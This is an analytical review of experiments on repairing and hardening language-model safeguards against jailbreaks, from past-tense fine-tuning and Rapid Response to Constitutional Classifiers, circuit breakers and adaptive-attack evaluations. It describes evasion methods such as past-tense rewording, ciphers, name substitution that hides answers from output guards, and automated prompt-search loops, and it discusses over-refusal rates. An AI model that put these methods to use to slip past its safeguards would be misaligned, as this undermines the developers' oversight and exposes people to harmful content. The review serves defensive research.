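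Ranum would call much of it "penetrate and patch". His criticism is strong, because each round of fixes leaves other attacks to be found. But his remedy requires a list of everything the system should do, which the maker of a general assistant doesn't have. Patching can still be worthwhile if each fix removes many attacks at once and the remaining ones are hard to find. It is much less useful if attackers can get around a fix by rewording their requests.

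Developers can still limit the damage from a jailbreak by permitting only what is known to be safe. They cannot list every safe sentence, but they can list the files an assistant may open and the payments it may make, so a jailbreak gives the attacker little to use. Such limits help far less when the answer itself is harmful, because nobody can take back instructions that a user has already read.

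## Experiments that repair a safeguard with attacks already found

Experiments can measure how many attacks one fix stops. Researchers train the safeguard on examples of a known attack, then test it on new prompts. In the experiments so far, these repairs have mostly worked well against the same kind of rewording applied to other requests, less well against altered versions of the attack, and poorly against different attacks.

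### Training against the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to repair the weakness they had found. They randomly split their 100 harmful requests in half, made 394 past-tense rewordings of one half (about eight per request), and paired each rewording with the same short refusal. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, adding ordinary conversations so that the model wouldn't refuse too often. They tested the trained model on the other 50 requests, with up to 20 past-tense attempts at each.

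All four versions of the repair used the same 394 refusals and differed only in the number of ordinary conversations. The mix included about 19,300 ordinary conversations when refusals made up 2% of it, and about 900 when they made up 30%. The researchers measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success (%, GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal (%) |
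|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Out of 1,000 borderline harmless requests, the unrepaired model would wrongly refuse about 30, the version with 2% refusals about 60, and the version with 5% about 220. Larger shares of refusals gave no more protection and blocked many more harmless requests. Most users seldom send borderline requests, though. If one request in 100 were borderline, the 5% version would wrongly refuse about two borderline requests in every 1,000 requests overall.

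The 2% version did better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which had an attack success rate of 27% and an over-refusal rate of 19%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the balance further.

The test used only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. The difference between 0% and 2% therefore means little, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The "no repair" row also seems to come from all 100 requests, because the Llama-3 judge's figure for that row is 47%, and 50 requests could only give an even percentage. Neither problem could explain a fall from 74% to almost zero.

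The patch therefore carried over to harmful requests that the model had not trained on. However, the same language model wrote the rewordings for training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired model would refuse a question about the past that a person had phrased differently, or a request written as a poem. The over-refusal test also used the benchmark's own harmless requests, not harmless questions about the past, so the repaired model might refuse a history student's questions more often than the table suggests.

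### Repairs that did not carry over

The past-tense experiment also included R2D2, an open model whose developers had trained it against GCG, an automated method that searches for a nonsense string to add to a request. Under the GPT-4 judge, R2D2 gave harmful answers to 23% of direct requests, 98% of past-tense requests and 94% of future-tense requests. Its past-tense rate was the highest of any model in the experiment. Under the Llama-3 judge, its past-tense rate was 56%, still far above its 21% for direct requests.

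Training R2D2 against GCG was not enough to protect it from past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results can't show whether that training left its resistance to such requests unchanged or made it worse, because R2D2 was already weak against direct requests and they did not test the same model without the GCG training.

OpenAI's models show a similar contrast. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took GCG strings that had worked on Vicuna, an older open model, and tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The table gives the success rates, as judged by Llama-3.

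| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 47 | 1 |
| Past tense, 20 attempts | 47 | 65 |

In a regression test containing only the old strings, OpenAI would have appeared to have almost solved the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the fall to 1% as a sign that developers patch known attacks. But strings found on Vicuna might work less well on GPT-4o even without a patch, which may explain part of the fall. Either way, the newer model's resistance to one attack did not predict its resistance to the other.

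The same caution applies to *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which reports that a small trained add-on cut the success rate of three known attack methods on Gemma-9B from 100% to 0%. One of these methods was a simplified version of GCG, and GPT-4o had also nearly stopped GCG strings but still answered past-tense questions.

### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, accept that some attacks will get through and ask how much a developer can learn from the first one. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their strongest method has five steps:

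1. The developer observes one successful example of each attack strategy.
2. A language model summarises how the example works and writes similar attacks with other harmful aims. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer retrains a guard classifier on all these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the guard's cut-off until the system refuses about as often as it did before.
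5. The researchers test the guard on new attacks that use the same strategies, and then on altered versions of those strategies.

In the book club example, the developer might start from the heroine's letter and have a language model write similar letters about other novels. The same-strategy test would use more letters, and the altered version might be a diary.

The six strategies included hiding a request in an unfinished table or computer program, leading up to it over several messages, and writing it in a cipher. For the altered versions, the researchers hid the request in an unfinished paragraph, encoded the messages or switched to Morse code. They tested three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B) protected by Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier from Meta.

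On average, the retrained guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. With these reductions, an attack that originally worked 60% of the time would work at most 0.25% of the time if unchanged and 4% of the time if altered. A 4% chance still matters if attackers can keep trying.

Peng and colleagues compared retraining the guard with four other ways of using the same examples:

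- A language model wrote text patterns, and the system blocked any prompt that matched one. This reduced success more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but held up much less well on altered versions.
- A simple classifier sorted prompts by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It also did noticeably worse on altered versions.
- The guard received the five most similar known attacks as examples along with each new prompt. This lost less of its effect on altered versions than the text patterns did.
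- The system added a short reminder about safety to each prompt. This sometimes worked better on altered versions than on the originals, but improved little when the researchers generated more examples.

The generated attacks accounted for much of the retrained guard's success. When the guard was trained on only the observed examples, repeated to make a data set of the same size, 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% did. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the training attacks reduced the share of test attacks that succeeded by about 40%, although the improvement was not steady from one model to the next.

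All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests, and retraining the guard raised refusals least. The test was an easy one because it used WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT prompts filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few were likely to be borderline. The guard had also trained on harmless WildChat prompts, which Peng and colleagues say probably helped. A small increase on this test is not comparable with the 22% in the past-tense repair, where the harmless requests resembled harmful ones.

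### Noticing a new attack

A developer can use Rapid Response only after noticing a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a later check can detect harmful answers, even if it is too slow or expensive to block them as they appear. Their experiment used a single automatic judge to identify successful attacks, so it could not measure how many a real developer would miss.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how well detectors keep up with new jailbreaks. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. With the cut-off set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000, weekly retraining raised the share of jailbreaks caught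 from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same share as retraining on human labels.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. They may change faster in practice than in this data, since the researchers generated about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by sampling from 76 templates according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website. When they tried two automated attacks that were not in the data, the detector retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts could widen such gaps, because it would label each missed attack as harmless and then learn from that label.

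Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effects. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the monitor separates the harmful request from the text around it and tries ten other harmful requests in its place. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the surrounding text as a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the harmful prompts from the two unfamiliar attacks. It also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, or 10,000 per million, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

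The monitor seems poorly suited to rephrasing attacks. It can separate a question from a role-play script and try the script on other questions, but in a poem or a past-tense question, the request can't be separated from its wording, so there is no script to reuse. The same is true when a member of the book club asks for the heroine's letter. Piet and colleagues deliberately left out jailbreaks written for a single request. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it.

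Another approach is to retrain a guard on prompts unlike its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested a fixed guard, Llama Guard, on 100 unsafe requests. It caught 72% when they were plainly worded, but only 50% when they were placed in a template, 20% when written into computer code and 12% when encoded in Base64. The researchers' own guard measures how far a prompt's activations lie from those of its training data, and retrains on prompts that lie far away. It detected 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and typically needed only two training updates to reach its best performance against a new attack.

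Code and Base64 look very different from ordinary requests, but a good rewording may not. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats to a commercial guard. AdaptiveGuard flagged none of the prompts for two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, and only 20–60% of the prompts for the other four threats. A harmful request reworded as a question about the past might look just as ordinary.

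Staff at Sangfor, the Chinese security company that owns the commercial guard, find new jailbreak techniques in customer reports, internal red-team exercises, research papers and online forums, rather than relying on automatic detection. They confirm each technique and supply at least 30 examples of it, whereas Rapid Response used one example per strategy. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable for such varied techniques, and say human confirmation also makes it harder for attackers to feed the system bad training data.

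### From one repair to the next attack

In Rapid Response, the researchers chose the altered attacks. No attacker studied the repaired guard to design an attack that would defeat it, and Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew the method might do so. The guard also trained on examples of all six strategies, so each altered attack closely resembled one in the training data. The benchmark did not include past-tense questions or verse.

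The Sangfor study differs in that the threats came from real customer traffic and the company repaired its guard against them one after another. We can therefore see how well the guard handled each threat just before training on it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of blocked prompts that were harmful.

| Threat, in order of repair | Original guard | Just before its own repair | Just after its own repair |
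|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Earlier repairs helped only slightly with later threats. Five rounds of training, two of them on other ways of disguising a request, raised the score on requests disguised with mathematical symbols by 10.7 points. Training on that disguise itself raised the score by another 28.3 points.

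Repairs carried over better to other attacks that used the same technique. Ming and colleagues also tested the final guard on versions of the three disguises that they reproduced from other researchers' attacks. It scored between 92.4 and 97.1, while the original guard had scored between 71.5 and 82.2. This is somewhat stronger evidence than a test on variants of the company's own examples. Still, one small open guard without the company's training scored 97.8 on the role-play version, so not all of these attacks were hard to detect.

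The role-play repair also reduced over-refusal. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 97.7% and blocked only 1.7%. For each new disguise, the company had generated harmful and harmless prompts in roughly equal numbers, so the guard could not succeed by treating the style as a sign of harm. Some of the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones. The past-tense repair by Andriushchenko and Flammarion used ordinary conversations as its harmless examples, which may be one reason its over-refusal rate rose so much.

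These results come from the company that sells the guard. It chose the six threats from 15 that arose over about two months and drew the main tests from its own traffic. It reports that the automated process repaired the guard against 14 of the 15. The process failed on an attack in languages with little available text, because the models that wrote the training examples were also weak in those languages.

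### Harm before the patch

A repair comes too late to stop the attack that prompted it, however well it generalises. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. It works better when an attacker needs prolonged access to a jailbroken model, because a patch can cut off that access. It also works better when people first try new jailbreaks on minor requests, such as getting the model to swear, because this warns the developer.

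In the book club, a patch made the same evening would protect most members if the first one to learn the ending kept it to herself, but nobody if she posted it to the group. The guard's success rate would be the same in both cases, so experiments on guards can't show whether the harm before a patch is tolerable. That depends on what attackers want and how much they can do with each answer.

### Choosing examples for breadth

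A developer with many known attacks has to decide which ones to train on. Fifty role-play scripts may teach a model little more than five if they all work the same way. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tried to choose varied examples by looking at a model's activations instead of the prompts' wording. They collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded the activations each one produced in Mistral 7B, an open model with weak safety training. Prompts from different families of attack often produced similar activations.

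The researchers reduced each prompt's activations to 25 numbers, which kept 73% of the variation. They then built the training set one prompt at a time. If **z** is the list of numbers for a candidate prompt, its score is

score = smallest distance between **z** and any prompt already chosen

and the prompt with the highest score comes next. In this way, each new prompt is as different as possible from everything already in the set. The researchers compared this method with choosing prompts at random, and kept the harmless part of the training data the same. The table shows how many of about 2,000 attack prompts the trained model explicitly refused on each of two tests.

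| Attack examples in training | WildJailbreak, varied | WildJailbreak, random | Combined techniques, varied | Combined techniques, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The varied sets did better in every comparison, including those with 70 and 90 examples, but the gains were small, between 5 and 37 extra refusals, or less than two percentage points. The number of examples mattered far more. On WildJailbreak, going from 50 to 60 random examples tripled refusals. That jump might also mean results vary a good deal between training runs, which the table does not report.

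Kang and colleagues argue that activations are a better guide to variety among prompts than categories such as role play or obfuscation. Their experiment compared their method only with random choice, so it doesn't establish this. A stronger test would also compare it with a set containing equal numbers of prompts from each category, and would measure over-refusal.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to stay safe while its activations were altered to simulate the effects of attacks. When every alteration was designed to make the model begin with the same agreeable phrase, the simulated states resembled those of only a few families of real attacks, and this coverage soon stopped growing. When the researchers searched for varied alterations without a fixed target, coverage grew across all the families and the model became more robust. Because coverage and safety both rose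 as training went on, the correlation alone does not prove that broader coverage caused the improvement.

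## Experiments with safeguards meant to stop unseen attacks

Rapid Response and the Sangfor repairs both start from an example of the attack. Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that don't need one, mostly by teaching a model or a guard to recognize harm however a user phrases the request. These safeguards are harder to test than a repair, because researchers can't collect attacks that no one has thought of yet. The closest substitute is to invite people to try to break the safeguard and see how far they get.

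### Checking answers as well as requests

A member of the book club can ask for the ending in many ways, but every answer that gives it away must convey that the husband dies. If harmful answers vary less than the requests for them, a guard classifier that checks answers has less to learn than one that checks requests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built guards of both kinds at Anthropic. The guards cover a single area: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early experiments, the researchers had trained models on attacks that had succeeded, and found that the lesson did not reliably carry over, for example from text to computer code. Their method starts from written rules instead:

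1. The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model that has learned to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests on all these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. The developer multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
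4. The developer trains one guard on requests and another on answers. The answer guard makes a new estimate of the danger at every token and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a limit.

Because of step 3, the guards learn from known attacks, but the list of forbidden subjects does not depend on those attacks. The developer can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and generating new examples.

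Anthropic tested a first version through a bounty programme on HackerOne. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. They knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. To earn the full bounty, a method had to get answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. None of the 113 reports met this standard. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

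The best reports relied heavily on rewording. Some attackers replaced the harmful question with an innocent-looking one on a related subject. Others drew out very long answers that happened to mention many items on the automatic grader's checklist, and the grader could award points for these incidental mentions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these attackers exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the safeguards. That is plausible, but as with past-tense questions, an answer to an innocent question may still contain what the asker wanted.

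This first version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. The researchers then trained guards that needed less computation and had a longer list of permitted subjects, this time for chemical weapons only. They tested these guards on jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training examples. The guarded model refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without guards. The guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. Red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking the first version but never attacked this one, which refused less ordinary traffic and needed less computation.

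The study supports checking answers, since answer guards performed better than request guards on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. In a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, about 14% succeeded against safety training alone, 2% with the request guard added and 0.5% with both guards. The case for checking answers may be weaker for other kinds of harm. Help with a weapon depends on particular technical facts, whereas a false news story or an insult can take almost as many forms as the request for it.

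### Reading the request and the answer together

Attackers got past the answer guard by disguising the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that worked on Anthropic's earlier design. In one, the attacker scatters a harmful question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and has the model put it back together. In the other, the model replaces sensitive names with innocent ones. A book-club member could ask for a letter in which every funeral becomes a picnic, and the answer guard would receive only a letter about a picnic. The theorem by Glukhov and colleagues also relies on a filter that receives the output without the code used to disguise it.

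Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one of these attacks and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

To fix this, they used a single guard that reads the request and the answer together as the model writes. This increased the computation the guards needed by half. To reduce it, they added a first guard that needs less computation, checks everything, and passes about 10% of traffic to the full guard. Since the first guard refuses nothing itself, many false alarms are acceptable.

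In the final version, a probe replaces the cheap guard. A probe is a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model has computed anyway, so it costs almost nothing to run. In training, the researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens, which stops a single alarming word from condemning a whole answer. If the score is high, the full guard also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two:

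final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × guard score

The combination works well partly because the probe and the guard make different mistakes. Their verdicts on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two separate guards. By contrast, the same past-tense wording weakened both OpenAI's o1 models and the filter on them.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to those of the older design.

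| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Cost of guards (%) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer guards | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One guard for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cheap guard, then full guard | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then full guard | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The fall in cost is the clearest result, while the gain in security is less certain because the tests found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 of them, and if each occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The protected model, the test questions and the payment rules also changed between some tests.

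Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and their two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. The new architecture therefore explains little of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The best attacks came from people with time and expertise. Red teamers found four jailbreaks that got the older design to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. They found one for the single guard, after 100 hours. In the bounty programme, nobody found one for the design with a low-compute guard in front, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

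### Training on the model's internal activity

Two methods from 2024 tried to make the model itself safer by working on its activations. The models used in those experiments are now obsolete, but later work has borrowed from both methods.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, searched for harmful changes to the activations instead. If f(x) stands for the activations that an input x produces at some layer, and g for the rest of the model, the training minimises

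the largest value of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), for any change δ no bigger than ε

where y is the correct output and the loss measures how far the model is from it. In other words, the researchers find the small internal change that does the most damage, then train the model to give the right output despite it.

The method assumes that very different inputs can lead to similar internal states. The heroine's letter, her diary and the husband's obituary may all activate what the book-club assistant has learned about the ending. Training on one altered state could then protect against several requests the developer never imagined. Some altered states correspond to no possible text, so part of the training may be wasted.

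The results varied greatly by task. Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that were not used in its training. Their method improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries, the advantage on unfamiliar human-written attacks was only 1.1%. In most of the image experiments, ordinary adversarial training made the classifier weaker against the unfamiliar attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later variant that aims the internal changes at particular harmful behaviours.

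Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach. They wanted to disrupt the model's activity whenever it begins to write something harmful, so that it produces nonsense or a refusal. Their training has two aims, which pull against each other:

loss on harmful text = cosine similarity between old and new activations, or 0 if that is negative

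loss on ordinary text = distance between old and new activations

The first part pushes the activations for harmful text to right angles with their original directions, and the second keeps other activations unchanged. For models that already refused well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful answers, so the model could not learn from the wording of a request. They argued that a developer would only need to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than find every dangerous input, an assumption that answer guards also rely on.

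The table shows how often attacks obtained harmful answers, in per cent. R2D2, the model trained against GCG strings, is a version of Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG strings | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
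| Other languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Average of ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers on the strings used in its training and far worse on rewritten requests. Circuit breakers protected more evenly across attacks, and models with them scored almost as well on general ability tests as they had without them. But of the attacks in the table, rewriting by another model was the most successful against both protected models.

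Later attacks succeeded far more often. Zou and colleagues had tested an attack that alters the numbers representing each input token, which requires full access to the model, and reported success rates of 9.6% and 15.7%. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% with a few simple changes to that kind of attack. Ordinary users cannot attack a model this way, so the result did not show that a text prompt could succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then reached 100% with text alone by training a language model to write prompts and rewarding it when one succeeded. The circuit-breaker training had evidently not covered every way to elicit a harmful answer.

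### Giving reasons in place of stock refusals

A developer can also try to teach the model why it should refuse. In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of a safety policy and reasons about it before answering. A policy describes harms and purposes, so in principle the reasoning should apply however a request is worded.

The past-tense experiment was an early test of this idea because it included o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its policies. The attack still worked on at least half of the requests, often after the model's reasoning had mentioned possible harm. Reasoning from a policy still requires judging which part of it applies, and rewording a request can change that judgment.

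Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the reasons given in refusals. They split each refusal in a training set into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained four open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying which parts of the refusal were used as the answer to each harmful request. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmless questions, which only look dangerous, come from XSTest. The jailbreak figure is the average of four public benchmarks.

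| Answer in the safety training | Harmless questions answered (%) | Plain harmful requests answered (%) | Jailbreak-style requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement | 48 | 2 | 25 |
| Statement and explanation | 39 | 2 | 21 |
| Explanation alone | 71 | 6 | 20 |

Dropping the stock statement nearly doubled the share of harmless questions the model answered, compared with keeping both parts, and made almost no difference on jailbreak-style requests. The model became slightly less safe on plain harmful requests from the table's benchmark, but its rate of unsafe responses on a second benchmark stayed at 2%. The model answered 80% of harmless questions with an explanation that named the requested action and 66% with a general explanation. The more specific explanation again made it slightly less safe.

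Two further experiments help explain the over-refusal. Kim and Kim began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase with no connection to refusal, and the share of harmless questions answered fell from 71% to 44%. A fixed opening is thus enough to cause much of the over-refusal. Next, they added a stock refusal only to training answers about requests containing the word "shoot". The model then answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%, while the share answered changed less for most other alarming words. The model had linked the refusal to the word, although refusals of questions containing "money" rose even when the stock refusal accompanied a different word.

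These findings fit the earlier evidence that models learn refusals as stock outputs and attach them to surface features. But the benefit is fewer needless refusals. The researchers used existing benchmarks, and no attacker tried to exploit a model that had learned only explanations. If a model over-refuses less, a developer might make other safeguards stricter, but the study did not test that combination.

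### The same verdict for the same meaning

Guard classifiers can also change their verdict when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of two polite refusals, both obviously harmless. One guard scored the first 0.98 for safety and the second 0.41, below the 0.5 needed to pass.

Their remedy requires no human labels. A language model writes several paraphrases of an answer and discards those whose meaning has changed. The guard scores each paraphrase, and the researchers choose a common target for the whole set. Training then reduces the average distance from that target:

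loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the scores and t is the target.

When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the training target, the guards became more consistent partly by labelling nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The researchers therefore choose the target based on how the scores are spread. Suppose five wordings of an answer that gives away the novel's ending receive safety scores of 0.20, 0.20, 0.22, 0.60 and 0.90. The average is 0.42, but the method trains the guard to move all five scores towards 0.20, on the assumption that the few high scores are probably mistakes. If most scores are high and a few are low, it sets a high target instead.

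The researchers tested six open guards. Before the training, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 confidently classified certain answers as unsafe, but for half of these, it classified at least one paraphrase as safe. The training cut the guards' average rate of changed verdicts by 44% to 81%, and five of the six became more accurate on a separate safety benchmark.

Pinneri and Louizos then rewrote answers in styles that the training had not included, such as legal language and pirate speech. Among answers that a guard confidently rated unsafe, the share whose verdict changed with rewording fell after training for all six guards. For the larger Llama Guard 3, it fell from 58% to 37%, so more than a third of these answers could still pass if reworded. Among answers confidently rated safe, the share rose for three of the six guards, which could mean more over-refusal.

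The quality of the paraphrases is also in doubt. The same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote them and checked their meaning. On a common test with human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted as equivalent met the researchers' own standard of similarity, though a stricter confidence limit could raise that share. Some of the training may therefore have taught the guards to ignore real differences in meaning.

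The method also rewords answers rather than requests, so it addresses rephrasing attacks only indirectly. It would help if a request written as a poem produced a harmful answer in verse and the guard recognised the content. Pinneri and Louizos say they aimed at natural variation in language, not deliberate attacks. They did not search for wording that the trained guard would miss.

### Why a defence must face an adaptive attacker

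Suppose the book club's assistant refuses every letter in a collection of 100 old attacks. If a member learns that its guard checks for funerals, she can ask about the husband's will instead. Her question is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. A fixed collection cannot include it, because the attacker writes it only after the developer has finished the guard.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-examined twelve published defences. Most of the original tests had used old attack prompts or general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. The new attacks worked in a loop, proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the most promising prompts to write the next batch. The researchers ran versions of this loop with three kinds of automated search, and also held an online competition with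 more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to succeed.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

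The design deliberately favours the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They also counted a scenario as broken if any of several hundred people succeeded, which is a severe test because more attempts give more chances of success. Only two of the twelve defences aim mainly at jailbreaks. Most of the others protect against instructions hidden in documents and similar material, so the overall result is weaker evidence about rewording than the headline figure suggests.

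Of the defences described above, only circuit breakers were among the twelve, and they failed completely. The twelve did not include latent adversarial training, training on explanations or semantic-consistency training. The classification tests by Casper and colleagues, the benchmarks used by Kim and Kim, and the paraphrases of Pinneri and Louizos measure how well these methods handle unfamiliar material, but not how well they withstand an attacker who has studied them. The past-tense questions worked against o1's policy reasoning even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not designed them against that model.

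Anthropic's guards have the best record. The 2025 bounty programme was an adaptive test by people, since participants knew the design, received feedback on their first submission and could adjust their attacks. The first version passed, but it refused almost half of ordinary traffic. A 2025 version that used less compute was not tested this way. Two later designs refused little enough traffic to be used in a product, and both passed the bounty programme. The one that screens traffic first with a guard that uses little compute then failed against experts with automated tools. The other, the final version, has been tested on only eight questions about weapons, over 1,736 hours of work by people Anthropic recruited. A more skilled group might need less time to get past it.

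## Independent tests of how hard a jailbreak is to find

Anthropic tested its own guards, whereas outside testers can run the same test on several companies' models. They measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, because knowing only that one exists isn't very informative. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. All of those systems would have failed a pass-or-fail test, though one took an expert ten minutes to break and another took more than seven hours.

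The effort a jailbreak takes also affects who can carry it out. Someone acting on impulse may give up after an hour, while a well-funded group can pay experts for months. Testers measure effort in money, working hours or attempts, which are hard to convert into one another. For example, a program that sends 10,000 prompts overnight makes many attempts but takes little of anyone's time.

Most of the effort figures are for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies explains that a harmful project can require many exchanges with a model, so a user needs a method that works consistently.

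### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four leading models. It starts from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 embed the harmful request in other text, such as a story or an unfinished document. The other 44 add something to the request, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up question. The researchers wrote their own versions of the techniques because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts already in circulation.

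A computer drew 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They tested the rest on all 72 requests in the area, and counted a combination as universal if it got harmful answers to at least 54, or three quarters.

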